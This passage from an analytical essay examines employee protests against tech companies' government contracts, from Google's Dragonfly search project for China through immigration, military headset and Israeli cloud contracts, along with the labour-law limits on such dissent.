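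In a report of more than a dozen pages, Zunger and his colleagues concluded that China would expect Google to act as part of its policing and surveillance system. They thought Google would find it difficult or impossible to challenge government requests, or to tell users how the authorities might use their data. Zunger planned to present these findings to Pichai, but executives repeatedly postponed the meeting, then held it in June 2017 without telling him. He left Google for another job soon afterwards and said he would otherwise probably have resigned over Dragonfly.

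Three other people who worked on the project supported Zunger's account. Caesar Sengupta, an executive with a leading role in Dragonfly, denied it, claiming there had been "no sidelining of privacy and security" (Gallagher, 2018, *Leadership of Google's Dragonfly Project*). Google declined to answer questions about the matter.

The dispute resumed after the leak. Privacy reviewers had approved parts of Dragonfly's code because its developers told them it did not involve user data. When they checked again in August 2018, they found that it did, and felt that their colleagues had deliberately misled them, according to The Intercept's *Former Google Scientist Tells Senate to Act* (2018). They also learned from the press that engineers had been collecting searches from 265.com, although Google's rules required privacy staff to review any analysis of people's searches.

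Members of the privacy team confronted the executives in charge. After a series of discussions, the executives stopped the engineers from using the 265.com data. One source said the data had been "integral to Dragonfly" and that losing it had "stopped progress". The team switched to Chinese-language searches from countries such as the United States and Malaysia, but these differ so much from searches made in China that engineers could hardly use them to improve the results. Google wanted accurate results so that it could be confident of beating Baidu before it launched. Managers then moved several groups of engineers to other markets, including India, Indonesia and Brazil. By 17 December, two sources considered the project finished, according to The Intercept's *Google’s Secret China Project “Effectively Ended” After Internal Confrontation* (2018).

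This internal control may have mattered more than the petitions because the privacy team had authority over something that Dragonfly needed. Managers could ignore a letter and hope that the anger would fade, as they seem to have done for months, but overruling the privacy team would have meant breaking Google's own procedures again, this time while reporters and members of Congress were watching. The number of people involved made little difference, as there were between six and eight privacy and security reviewers in 2017.

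But the review process had failed completely in 2017, when almost nobody knew about Dragonfly, and it worked in 2018 only after insiders had talked to a reporter. Two sources also told The Intercept that the leaks and the backlash inside and outside Google had forced executives to shelve the project. Executives who wanted to retreat may have welcomed a procedural reason to do so. The leak was probably the most effective thing any employee did, since it led to the letters, the second privacy dispute and the political reaction.

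A Google employee who knew about Dragonfly said its leaders' "biggest fear was that internal opposition would slow our operations". Beaumont reportedly wanted most people to first hear about the project on the day it launched. He later told colleagues that the leak might have ruined the chance of an early launch.

### Pressure from Washington and doubts about Beijing

Politicians from both parties wanted Google to stop Dragonfly, which makes the employees' influence harder to measure than in the Maven dispute, when the US government wanted Google to continue the work. Six senators called the plan "deeply troubling" within days of the leak, and 16 lawmakers wrote to Pichai in September. In early October, Vice President Mike Pence said that Google should "immediately end development" (Fleishman, 2018, *White House to Google*).

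Human rights groups also put pressure on Google, drawing on what employees had said. In an open letter of August 2018, Human Rights Watch (2018) and other groups cited the staff letter as evidence that some employees did not find Google's ethics processes meaningful or transparent. Google had told the groups that it could not answer questions based on leaks. It sent a fuller reply in October, but the groups found it unsatisfactory. In December, more than 60 groups called on Google to cancel the project and backed the employees' November letter in a statement published by Citizen Lab, an internet research group at the University of Toronto.

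Pichai defended the project publicly that autumn. He called it an experiment and said that Google could "serve well over 99 percent" of searches in China, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Employees urge Google to drop Chinese 'Dragonfly' project over human rights concerns* (2018). By that estimate, Dragonfly would have given people in China a second large search engine for everyday questions while blocking few of their searches. But this would not have resolved the critics' main concerns. Even a search for a doctor would still have been tied to the user's phone number, and the small share of searches that Google blocked would have included the subjects on which the government most wanted to keep people ignorant.

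On 11 December Pichai told the House Judiciary Committee that Google had "no plans to launch a search service in China", but he would not promise never to build a tool for censorship and surveillance there. He admitted that more than 100 people had worked on Dragonfly at one point; insiders put the figure closer to 300. In July, Google's search chief, Ben Gomes, had talked of launching between January and April 2019. The Intercept (2018) concluded that Pichai's statement about launch plans could be true only if Google had slowed the project since the leak.

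Google might have failed to launch on time anyway, because it needed the Chinese government's permission. Managers told Dragonfly's staff that the main obstacle was the trade war between the United States and China, which had slowed talks with Chinese officials. In July 2018, Beaumont told employees that, apart from trade, there was "a positive consensus across government entities" for letting Google return. He had reason to encourage them, though, because they were building the product. Gomes told the same staff to have the search engine ready in case "suddenly the world changes".

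Employees were therefore only part of the reason Google has no censored search engine in China, though they probably did end its preparations for one. Without the leak, Google would most likely have finished Dragonfly and kept it ready until relations improved.

### Termination and what followed

Many employees did not believe Google had stopped working on Dragonfly. In March 2019, some of them reported about 900 changes to its code between December and February, which Google dismissed as "wholly inaccurate speculation", according to TechSpot (2019). Engineers may change code while closing a project, so the number of changes does not show that development continued. A spokesperson said that month that no work was under way and team members had moved to new projects.

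On 16 July 2019, Google said publicly for the first time that it had ended Dragonfly for good. Senator Josh Hawley asked Karan Bhatia, Google's vice president for public policy, whether the company had abandoned the project. "Yes, we have terminated that," Bhatia replied, according to the transcript Hawley's office published in *Senator Hawley Grills Google Exec During Judiciary Committee Hearing* (2019). Google had a strong reason to sound definite. Hours earlier, President Trump had said he would look at investigating the company for treason, after the investor Peter Thiel accused it of being infiltrated by Chinese agents, The Independent reported. A Google spokesperson later told BuzzFeed News that Bhatia's answer did not reflect a new development. Asked whether Google might launch a censored search app in future, the spokesperson said only that it had "no plans" to.

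No revival of Dragonfly has become public since. The closest project was Isolated Region, a planned cloud service that would have let a local company control customers' data in China and some other countries. Bloomberg reported in 2020 that Google had scrapped it. Dragonfly therefore counts as a stopped project, and it has stayed stopped for more than seven years. That is longer than Google kept its pledge on weapons, even though it never promised to stay out of Chinese search. Worsening relations between the United States and China may explain this more than a change of mind among managers.

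The August letter achieved less. Google is not known to have given ordinary employees seats on an ethics review body, so they would still have had to find out about any new secret project before they could try to stop it.

### Facebook's tool for China

Facebook had tried something similar with much less resistance from its staff. In November 2016 the *New York Times* reported that the company had developed software to hide posts from users' news feeds in particular places. A Chinese partner, rather than Facebook, would probably have chosen the posts to hide. Several employees who had worked on the tool left after expressing misgivings, but no public campaign followed. The newspaper found no sign that Facebook had offered the software to the Chinese authorities.

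Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, later described much closer cooperation. In her memoir *Careless People* and in testimony to a Senate subcommittee in April 2025, she alleged that Facebook had worked with the Chinese Communist Party to build and test censorship tools. In a complaint to the US securities regulator, she described plans for a "chief editor" who could remove posts and even shut the service down during unrest. Meta, Facebook's parent company, called her testimony false and said that its interest in China had been public for years and that it does not operate its services there. If she is right, the employees who left in 2016 knew things that could have started a much larger protest.

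Facebook never launched the service. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in 2019 that he had worked for years to enter China but could not agree on terms with the government, which never let the company in. Facebook's plan failed without a staff revolt, so the Chinese government might well have blocked Dragonfly even if Google's employees had not protested, although Beaumont was confident that officials were ready to welcome Google back.

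## Contracts that survived protest, and new limits on dissent, 2018–2022

While Google was giving up Maven and Dragonfly, managers at Microsoft, Salesforce and Amazon turned down very similar requests from their staff. Most of the disputed contracts outlasted the protests by years. Google also became harder for employees to influence from 2019, when it restricted internal discussion and dismissed several employees who had organised protests.

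### Software for the immigration agencies

In spring 2018 the Trump administration began separating children from parents who had crossed the Mexican border illegally. That June, social media users found a January blog post in which Microsoft had called itself "proud" to supply cloud services to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). MediaWell reported that more than 100 employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel its $19.4 million contract with ICE and to refuse clients who violate international human rights law. The letter soon had more than 300 signatures, according to The Verge Today's *Microsoft ice employees signatures protest*.

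Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, called the separations "abhorrent" but kept the contract. He told staff that ICE used Microsoft's cloud for email, calendars, messaging and documents, and that the company had no part in separating families (Bach, 2018, *CEO Satya Nadella Says He's Against Family Separation*). Microsoft had claimed more in its January post, writing that the service could help ICE "accelerate facial recognition and identification". Both accounts could be true, since the post advertised the product's capabilities and Nadella described how ICE was using it. President Trump ordered an end to the separations the day after the letter became public, which removed the signers' most urgent reason for protest without any change at Microsoft.

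In March 2018, Salesforce took on Customs and Border Protection (CBP) as a client. CBP was buying software for human resources, managing border activities and communicating with the public, according to *Salesforce Employees Petition CEO Marc Benioff Over Contracts With Border Authorities* (Meyer, 2018). More than 650 employees asked chief executive Marc Benioff to reconsider the contract. He answered that separating families was "immoral", that Salesforce's software was not involved, and that he was proud of his staff for organising, according to Fortune's *Marc Benioff Is ‘Proud’ of Salesforce Employees Protesting Contracts With Border Authorities* (2018). The company kept the contract and pledged $1 million to help the families.

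Some outsiders also pressed Salesforce to change that position. RAICES, a Texas charity for migrants, turned down $250,000 from the company (Bach, 2018, *Why a Nonprofit That Helps Separated Migrant Families Turned Down a $250,000 Donation*). More than 20 organisations that used Salesforce's software, including Greenpeace, backed the employees' demand in an open letter (Fight for the Future, 2018, *Drop the contract!*). The nearest Salesforce came to a concession was later setting up an office for the "ethical and humane use" of its products, which did not change the contract.

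Some of the disputed contracts were small. In 2019 GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that hosts computer code, renewed a contract with ICE worth roughly $200,000, and its employees protested. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft staff circulated a letter supporting the protesters, arguing that the contract made all of them "complicit". GitHub kept the contract and promised $500,000, more than its value, to charities that help immigrants.

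Both parent companies still had immigration agencies as customers in 2026. ICE more than tripled the data it stored on Microsoft's cloud in the six months to January 2026, according to leaked documents that The Guardian obtained and Singh summarised for Reuters. Microsoft replied that it did not believe ICE was using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. At Salesforce, more than 1,400 employees signed a new letter in February 2026 after reports that the company had pitched AI to help ICE hire 10,000 agents quickly and vet incoming tips (HR Brew's *Salesforce employees respond to CEO Marc Benioff's insensitive ICE comment* (2026)). *The Buddhist Community Calling Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff to Action* (Madrid-Lilly, 2026) describes how, that September, students of the late Buddhist teacher Thích Nhất Hạnh, whom Benioff admired, delivered a letter to the company's San Francisco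 plaza asking for much the same thing as employees had in 2018.

### HoloLens headsets for the US Army

HoloLens is a Microsoft headset that lays virtual graphics over the wearer's view of the real world. In November 2018 the US Army awarded Microsoft $479 million to develop prototypes of a military version, the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS). The company could eventually have delivered more than 100,000 headsets, according to CNN (2019).

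In February 2019, employees published a letter asking Microsoft to cancel the contract, stop developing any weapons technology, and appoint an outside ethics board with the power to enforce that policy (Auganix's *Microsoft employees call on company to end $479 million IVAS contract* (2019)). More than 100 people signed within days, and the organisers soon counted over 250. The employees wrote that Microsoft had licensed technology to the military before but had "never crossed the line into weapons development".

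The signers had a reasonable case for calling IVAS a weapons project. The Army wanted the headset to increase soldiers' "lethality". The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, describes in *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)* a link between the display and a soldier's rifle sight that would have let the soldier see through the sight without raising the weapon to the eye. By contrast, Google's software for Maven only labelled objects for an analyst to review. Some employees also felt misled because they had worked on HoloLens when Microsoft was presenting it as a tool for architects and gamers, according to Task & Purpose's *‘We do not want to become war profiteers’*.

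Microsoft replied in a statement published by GeekWire that it had already considered the matter and remained committed to supplying the Defense Department. Nadella told CNN that the decision was "not about 50 people or 100 people" but about Microsoft's responsibilities as a company in a democracy.

In 2021 the Army gave Microsoft a production contract for IVAS worth up to $22 billion. According to Data Center Dynamics, the programme then ran into delays, hardware faults, soldiers' complaints and resistance in Congress. In February 2025 Microsoft asked to hand the contract to Anduril, a defence company founded by Palmer Luckey, creator of the Oculus virtual reality headset. In April the Army agreed, stopped testing IVAS and dropped its plans to field it. Microsoft expected to remain the preferred cloud supplier.

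Microsoft stopped making military headsets six years after employees wrote a letter asking it to. Nothing in the record connects the letter to that decision, which was due to soldiers' disappointment with the headsets. On the outcome scale, the protest led to no change.

The Army kept looking for a headset and divided more than $350 million between Anduril and a start-up called Rivet for prototypes of a successor, according to DefenseScoop's *Army awards more than $350M in contracts for Soldier Borne Mission Command* (2025). Meta had joined Anduril's effort a few months earlier (Bort, 2025, *Meta and Anduril work on mixed reality devices for the US military*). Rivet had delivered its first 70 prototypes by October 2026, its chief executive told Terrill (2026) for *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses*. If Microsoft had given in to the protest in 2019, other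 suppliers would probably have taken over then too, although few companies had comparable hardware.

### Amazon's face recognition

Amazon's Rekognition service can compare a face in a photograph with a database of known faces. In May 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) published records showing that Amazon had sold it to police in Florida and Oregon. The next month, Amazon employees wrote to Jeff Bezos, the company's founder and chief executive, asking Amazon to stop selling face recognition to the police and to stop hosting Palantir, whose software ICE used. An anonymous employee wrote in October that about 450 colleagues had signed the letter.

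Amazon kept selling Rekognition to the police despite the employees' 2018 letter. Andy Jassy, who ran its cloud business, defended the service at a staff meeting that November and said Amazon would cut off customers who used it to violate people's rights. The employees had objected that Amazon could hardly tell how the police were using it.

On 10 June 2020, Amazon announced a one-year pause in police use of Rekognition, and in May 2021 it extended the pause indefinitely. This was a change in company policy, but the staff letter probably played only a small part in it. Amazon had resisted its employees for two years and moved only amid the protests over George Floyd's killing. By then, tests had also damaged the product's reputation. An ACLU test of Rekognition falsely matched 28 members of Congress with police mugshots, and a 2019 study by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini found that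 Amazon's software misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. The employees may have made some managers more willing to accept these criticisms, but no public evidence shows it.

The pause was also narrower than staff had wanted. It applied to police use of face recognition, and Amazon continued to host ICE's suppliers. In 2024 a Justice Department list showed that the FBI had started a project using Rekognition, though not necessarily its face-matching feature.

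### The argument from democratic authority

Microsoft's executives defended military work on democratic grounds. Brad Smith, the company's president, made the case in *Technology and the US military* (2018), four months before the HoloLens letter. He wrote that in the United States, civilians control the military through the executive branch, Congress and the courts. Voters can remove those civilians but not a software company's managers or engineers. If a few large suppliers refused to arm the country, he argued, they would be making defence policy without having been elected. Nadella said Microsoft would not "withhold technology from institutions that we have elected in democracies".

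Smith added that people who understand new technology should keep taking part in discussions about how armies use it. "We think we'll be more persuasive if we're engaged," he told Versano and Heath, noting that Microsoft had sued the government several times over surveillance and immigration. Employees who objected to a project could ask to move to another. Bezos broadly agreed and called it a mistake for large technology companies to turn their backs on the military, according to Back to Back Latest News (2018).

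This argument is strongest against a company-wide ban. The Microsoft signers wanted the whole firm to stop developing weapons, which would have bound colleagues who disagreed with them. Some of those colleagues were veterans, and some presumably saw defence work as a duty or as good engineering. A supporter might give the reason Luckey gives in *Turning Soldiers into Superheroes*, that the United States loses more troops in training than in combat, so a headset for realistic training could save many lives. Supporters published far less than objectors, partly because they were getting what they wanted. The letters therefore don't show how large either group was.

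Employees replied that an elected government's right to decide which wars to fight does not entitle it to every company's products. American law lets most suppliers decline a military contract, they argued, and the government can then hire someone else. They added that moving to another team does little for an engineer whose finished work the company has already put to a new use. "We did not sign up to develop weapons," wrote the HoloLens signers, who wanted a say in what Microsoft did with their work. Laura Nolan, who had resigned from Google over Maven, replied to Bezos in the *Financial Times* under a headline denying that technology workers were "bullies".

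Microsoft did not apply the argument consistently either. Smith said in 2019 that the company had refused to sell face recognition to a California police force because of the risk of wrongful stops, even though elected officials also oversee the police. He could defend the difference by saying that defence is a special case or that the technology was not yet accurate enough, but managers would still be judging which uses by a democratic government are acceptable, and the dispute with staff would be about who inside the company should make that judgement. The claim that staying engaged brings influence is hard to test because Microsoft has not published any change to IVAS that it won by taking part.

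The immigration contracts fit the argument less well than the military ones. Nadella and Benioff publicly condemned the government's policy while their companies kept supplying the agencies involved. Their main defence was that email and recruitment software had nothing to do with the family separations. This defence relied on the software's distance from the harm, so it would weaken as the software became more useful to agents in the field.

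### Google's new rules and the dismissals of 2019

Google's largest protest of the period was over its handling of sexual harassment, not its customers. In November 2018, 20,000 employees and contractors walked out, which, as Belfield noted, helped end forced arbitration for full-time staff. Two of the organisers, Claire Stapleton and Meredith Whittaker, left in 2019 after accusing Google of retaliating against them, which Google denied.

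Google then restricted the internal openness that had made the Maven and Dragonfly protests possible. Until 2018, most employees could read most internal documents, argue on company-wide mailing lists and question the founders at a weekly company-wide meeting. In August 2019, Google issued community guidelines that discouraged "a raging debate over politics or the latest news story" at work and told managers and forum moderators to step in. It also warned staff against opening documents they did not need for their jobs, and in November it made the company-wide meeting monthly. Laura Nolan recalled in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Beatrice Nolan, 2026) that Google also closed many mailing lists and its internal social network.

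That autumn, employees discovered that Google was adding a tool to their browsers that reacted when someone created a calendar event with more than 100 guests. They suspected managers wanted early warning of protests. Google said the tool only showed a reminder and was meant to reduce unwanted invitations.

Google had reasons for some of these changes beyond suppressing dissent. Employees had leaked company meetings to reporters as they happened, and a workforce that had grown to around 100,000 could not keep secrets under rules written for a much smaller one. Some staff also found the political arguments exhausting. But the new rules also made it harder for employees to discover a project like Dragonfly and tell colleagues about it.

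In August 2019, Google employees launched a petition asking the company not to bid for a US Customs and Border Protection cloud contract and not to support the immigration agencies until those agencies stopped "engaging in human rights abuses". The petition opened with 70 signatures, according to Fortune (2019), and later passed 1,000. On 25 November, Google dismissed four employees: Rebecca Rivers, Laurence Berland, Paul Duke and Sophie Waldman. Rivers had helped to start the petition. Google accused the four of repeatedly searching for and sharing information outside their jobs, and said one had tracked colleagues' calendars. They replied that the documents had been open to everyone and that Google was punishing them for organising.

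In December Google dismissed a fifth employee, Kathryn Spiers. She had written a browser notice with a message that employees had a right to organise. It appeared whenever colleagues visited the website of a consultancy known for advising companies against unions. Google said she had misused a security tool.

### What US labour law protects

The main federal statute, the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. It covers two engineers who jointly ask for better pay, and it covered the 20,000 who walked out over harassment, except any supervisors or independent contractors among them. The action must be linked to the employees' interests as employees. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court interpreted this link broadly enough to include appeals to lawmakers about the minimum wage, but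 added that some causes are too remote from the workplace to count.

The National Labor Relations Act may not protect employees who object to their employer's product. In 1953 the Supreme Court allowed a television station to dismiss technicians for disloyalty. The technicians, who were in a pay dispute with the station, had handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of its programmes without mentioning the dispute. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board found that nursing-home workers who reported excessive heat to a state hotline were not protected, because they had complained on behalf of the patients rather than themselves. An engineer who objects to a headset because of the people soldiers might kill with it is in a similar position.

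Employees can try to connect their objections to working conditions. They might argue that being made to work on weapons without being told is itself a working condition, or that a contract with ICE affects colleagues who are immigrants. The connection was clearer at Amazon, where the protest concerned safety in the company's own warehouses. In 2020 Amazon dismissed Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa, two office workers who had criticised warehouse conditions during the pandemic. Lawyers for the National Labor Relations Board found their complaint about the dismissals justified, and Amazon settled in 2021 by paying lost wages.

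The Google case might have established whether the law protects employees who protest against their employer's products or customers. In December 2020 the board's lawyers accused Google of unlawfully spying on employees and of dismissing Berland and Spiers for organising. They at first left out the others dismissed in November, but in 2021 they broadened the case to include opposition to the CBP work. Hearings began that August. In 2022 Google settled with the former employees on undisclosed terms before the judge had ruled, so the case set no precedent. American engineers who organise against a customer still cannot know in advance whether the law will protect them. Those whom Google dismissed in 2024 over Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with Israel, faced the same uncertainty.

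Even a clear win has limited value. The board can order an employer to reinstate workers and make up their lost pay, but it cannot fine the company. A case can also take years, and by then the organisers have usually found other jobs and the protest is over.

### Why these protests failed where the Maven protest succeeded

Belfield used five factors to analyse bargaining power. He listed the immigration campaigns among those that were not clearly successful but did not explain why. Two of his factors, the labour market and unionisation, can't explain why these campaigns had less success than the one against Maven. The labour market in 2018 and 2019 was as good for engineers at Microsoft as at Google, and none of these companies had a union of any size. Google's rules and dismissals shifted the structure of bargaining further towards managers, but only after Maven.

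Employees' commitment to the protests differed greatly between companies. About 5% of Google's full-time staff signed the Maven letter, compared with about 2% at Salesforce and 0.2% for each of the two letters at Microsoft. A dozen people also resigned over Maven, while no comparable group is known to have resigned over HoloLens. Nadella spoke of "50 people or 100 people," which was roughly how many he faced.

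The customers and products differed as well. Google depends on the public's goodwill, while Microsoft, Salesforce and Amazon's cloud division earn much of their money from businesses and governments. Microsoft had been supplying the Pentagon for four decades. ICE and CBP were mostly buying standard software that needed no special team, so objectors had no project to slow down or abandon. The exception was HoloLens, whose designers had rare skills and could have done real damage by leaving together. This suggests that employees' lack of commitment mattered more there than the technology.

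The five factors also leave out what a company loses by giving in. GitHub and Salesforce gave money away rather than drop contracts, so the income from those contracts can't have been their main concern. Their managers had more reason to fear setting a precedent, since a company that cancels one agency's email service has to explain why it still serves others, and the federal government is a very large customer. Smith had also promised the military "all the technology we create. Full stop", as quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Microsoft reaffirms support for DOD* (2018). Microsoft could not then cancel the HoloLens contract without breaking a public promise to the Pentagon. Google had made no such promise when its employees found out about Maven, so it could let the contract expire quietly.

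## Protests over cloud services for Israel's military, 2021–2025

In 2021 Israel awarded Google and Amazon Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion to supply cloud computing to its government. Microsoft lost the bid but kept selling cloud services to Israel's defence ministry on its standard terms. Staff at all three companies objected, in larger numbers after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and the war in Gaza began. Google and Amazon kept the contract unchanged, and Google dismissed dozens of employees after protests. Microsoft also dismissed protesters, but in September 2025 it stopped supplying some services to an Israeli intelligence unit.

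### What Nimbus supplies

Google and Amazon agreed to set up data centres in Israel where public bodies can store data and run software, including machine-learning tools. Israel's finance ministry announced the project as a cloud for "the government, the defense establishment and others", according to EFF, an American digital rights group.

Google describes Nimbus more narrowly, as a commercial service for ministries that accept its terms of service. It has said the work is "not directed at" sensitive or classified military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, contrasts this with training materials leaked to The Intercept in 2022. They showed that Google was offering Israeli departments, including the defence ministry, its full set of cloud AI tools. The tools could detect faces, track objects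 and carry out "sentiment analysis", an attempt to infer people's feelings from images, speech or writing.

Biddle reported in *Israel's leading arms makers required to use Google & Amazon cloud services* (2024) that Israel's defence ministry and army were both Nimbus customers, and that the country's leading arms manufacturers had to buy their cloud services from Google and Amazon, the project's two suppliers. Time magazine reported in April 2024 that the defence ministry had its own secure entry point to Google's cloud, and that Google had drafted a contract to bill the ministry more than $1 million for consulting.

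These documents show that Israel's military buys services through Nimbus, but reveal little about how it uses them. Google's statement would be accurate if the defence ministry used its cloud only for payroll, and might still be accurate if the ministry used it for intelligence, because "not directed at" describes the purpose of the contract rather than what the customer does. The *New York Times* report on facial recognition in Gaza that critics often cite concerned Google Photos, a consumer product open to anyone, and software from an Israeli company, rather than Nimbus. The employees' case against Nimbus therefore rested mainly on what the contract allowed.

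### A contract written to withstand protest

Cloud companies normally reserve the right to suspend customers who break their acceptable-use rules, so employees who object to a customer can look for a breach and ask managers to enforce the rules. Nimbus mostly removed this option because, according to Breese, neither company may shut down its services in Israel or deny them to particular government bodies. In 2021 a finance ministry lawyer told *The Times of Israel* that this would hold even if a boycott campaign pressured the companies.

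In October 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli outlets published details of the contract from leaked finance ministry documents. According to The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink*, Israel had made two unusual demands because it expected legal challenges over its use of the technology in the West Bank and Gaza. One bars Google and Amazon from restricting how Israel uses their products, even if that use breaks their normal terms of service.

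The other demand is for a secret warning, which officials called the "winking mechanism". If an American court ordered Google to hand over Israeli data and forbade the company to tell Israel, Google would pay the Israeli government 1,000 shekels. Israel would know from the amount which country had the data, because the telephone code of the United States is 1. Google and Amazon denied any legal wrongdoing in statements to Android Authority.

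The Guardian reported that Israeli officials had also worried that the companies might give in to employees or shareholders. By 2021 they had good reason to worry, because Google had left Project Maven after a staff revolt three years earlier and its employees had since petitioned against working for US immigration agencies.

The terms make it harder for Google to concede to employees. Google lost future business and some goodwill at the Pentagon when it let the Maven contract expire, but it broke no promise. To cut off the Israeli army, it would have to breach a contract with a government, pay any resulting damages, and explain to other governments why they should trust its cloud with their records. Employees can still put pressure on the company by resigning or refusing work, but they would need to apply far more than they did over Maven.

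The Nimbus contract's ban on excluding particular bodies matters as much as its ban on shutting down, because companies often settle disputes with a partial concession, such as dropping one agency or suspending one service. Google and Amazon gave up that option when they signed, before most of their employees had heard of the contract.

It's impossible to say whether the clauses changed the outcome. They would matter most if Google's managers were unsure about staying in Nimbus, and the managers showed no sign of wanting to leave. They defended the project and dismissed employees who disrupted the company in protest against it.

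### From an anonymous letter to the sit-ins

The first public protest came in October 2021, about five months after Google and Amazon signed the Nimbus contract, when the Guardian published a letter from employees of both companies. The employees asked the companies to withdraw from Nimbus and cut all ties with the Israeli military. They expected the technology to make the discrimination against Palestinians and their displacement harsher. More than 90 people at Google and more than 300 at Amazon had signed. They kept their names secret because they feared retaliation.

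Fewer than 0.1% of Google employees signed, compared with about 5% for the Maven letter. The restrictions and dismissals of 2019 may have discouraged people, and the subject may have too, since it divided staff more sharply than drones had. The signers also could not point to a specific injury. In their study of disputes over AI, Pi and colleagues cite the 2021 campaign as an example of employees who object in anticipation of harm. They found that protests tend to depend partly on how tangible the harm is and how clearly people can attribute it to someone.

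Ariel Koren, a marketing manager who had campaigned openly against Nimbus, said Google told her in November 2021 to move to Brazil or lose her job. She resigned in 2022. Google and the US labour board both investigated her retaliation complaint and found no wrongdoing.

The war in Gaza revived the campaign, which by then called itself No Tech for Apartheid. In March 2024 Google dismissed an engineer who had interrupted a speech by the head of its Israeli business. On 16 April, employees occupied a floor of Google's New York office and the California office of Thomas Kurian, who ran its cloud division. They stayed for several hours, until police arrested nine of them. Dawn reported that other staff protested outside Google buildings, including in Seattle.

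Google dismissed 28 people the next day and more over the following week. The organisers put the total at about 50 and said some of those dismissed had only been watching or talking to protesters. Google replied that it had confirmed every person's involvement, and that the protesters had damaged property, obstructed colleagues and made some feel threatened. Pichai told staff in a memo that "this is a business" and not a place to fight over disruptive issues. Some of those dismissed complained to the labour board that they had been protesting about their own working conditions, an uncertain argument that the employees dismissed in 2019 had also made.

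The sit-ins had no effect on the contract. Google could fire 50 people from a workforce of about 180,000 without delaying any work, and occupying an office gave managers a reason for dismissal that many other employees probably accepted. The campaign might have had more effect if a few hundred of the engineers who maintain the cloud service had refused to work on Nimbus, but it never had that much support among them.

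Amazon's employees protested less than Google's, although more of them had signed the 2021 open letter against the contract. In autumn 2025 Amazon suspended and then fired Ahmed Shahrour, an engineer who had criticised the contract in internal messages.

### The letter from DeepMind staff

In May 2024, nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of its staff, signed a letter that Time magazine made public in August. They wrote that military work undermined DeepMind's position as a leader in "ethical and responsible AI" and conflicted with Google's AI Principles. The letter linked to reports about Israel's military, but the employees said they were not taking a position on any particular war.

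DeepMind employees asked the laboratory's leaders to investigate whether armed forces and arms manufacturers were using Google's cloud, to cut off any that were, and to set up a body to keep DeepMind's technology from military customers in future. Their grievance was unusual because, when Google bought the laboratory in 2014, DeepMind's founders had obtained a promise that nobody would use its technology for military or surveillance purposes. Google later combined much of its AI research under DeepMind and sold the resulting models through its cloud division, so the promise no longer matched how the business worked.

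DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, answered at a staff meeting in June 2024 that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that cloud customers had to follow Google's terms of service. Four signers told Time in August that they had received no meaningful response. If the leaked Nimbus contract is accurate, Ibrahim's second point was weak for that project, because the contract stops Google from enforcing those terms.

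This letter was more likely to succeed than the sit-ins because some signers were hard to replace. But the signers set no deadline and made no threats, and few people are known to have left over the issue at the time. In February 2025 Google deleted the pledges on weapons and surveillance that the signers had cited. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer, resigned in 2026 partly because of Nimbus, and some of her colleagues turned to a union drive instead. On the outcome scale, none of the protests against Nimbus through the end of 2025 led to change at either supplier.

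### No Azure for Apartheid

In 2024, Microsoft employees who opposed the Israeli military's use of Azure, the company's cloud service, founded a campaign called No Azure for Apartheid. One of them, Hossam Nasr, had joined Microsoft in 2021 and worked on Azure without knowing that the army was a customer, according to In These Times' *AI’s Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*. In October 2024 he helped organise a vigil on the company's campus near Seattle for Palestinians killed in Gaza. Microsoft fired him by phone the next day. Like many dismissed technology workers, he kept campaigning, so dismissing organisers did not end their campaign.

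The campaigners timed their protests for Microsoft's public events. In April 2025 two engineers interrupted its 50th anniversary celebrations in front of Nadella and co-founder Bill Gates. In May another shouted at Nadella during his speech at the annual developers' conference, asking him to show "how Microsoft is killing Palestinians". Microsoft dismissed the engineers who had not already given notice.

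In February 2025 the Associated Press described a close partnership between Microsoft and Israel's defence ministry. Three months later, Fortune reported that Microsoft had acknowledged, apparently for the first time, selling AI and cloud services to the Israeli military during the war. Microsoft (2025) said it had heard "concerns from our employees and the public" and had responded with an internal review and an outside one. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza.

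Microsoft acknowledged in the same statement that the reviewers could have seen little, because the company cannot observe what customers do with its software on their own machines or what the Israeli government does on other companies' clouds. The campaign had won an investigation and some disclosure, but the investigators cleared the company.

### The stored phone calls

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian and its two Israeli partners published the far more specific allegation that Unit 8200, Israel's counterpart to the US National Security Agency, had been using Azure to store recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls. The evidence came from leaked company documents and 11 sources in Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*.

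The unit's own servers could store the calls of only tens of thousands of people it considered suspects. Its commander, Yossi Sariel, wanted to record nearly everyone, and in late 2021 he met Nadella to discuss moving the unit's data to the cloud. Engineers from Microsoft and the unit then built a separate, customised area within Azure. Israeli sources described the goal as storing "a million calls an hour". By July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though not all of it necessarily belonged to Unit 8200.

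Three intelligence sources told the reporters that the unit had used the recordings to plan air strikes in Gaza. Others said the system had saved Israeli lives by revealing attacks in advance. One officer who had served in the West Bank said it also provided excuses for arresting people when there was no good reason. The Israeli army said it worked with companies under legally supervised agreements and acted within international law.

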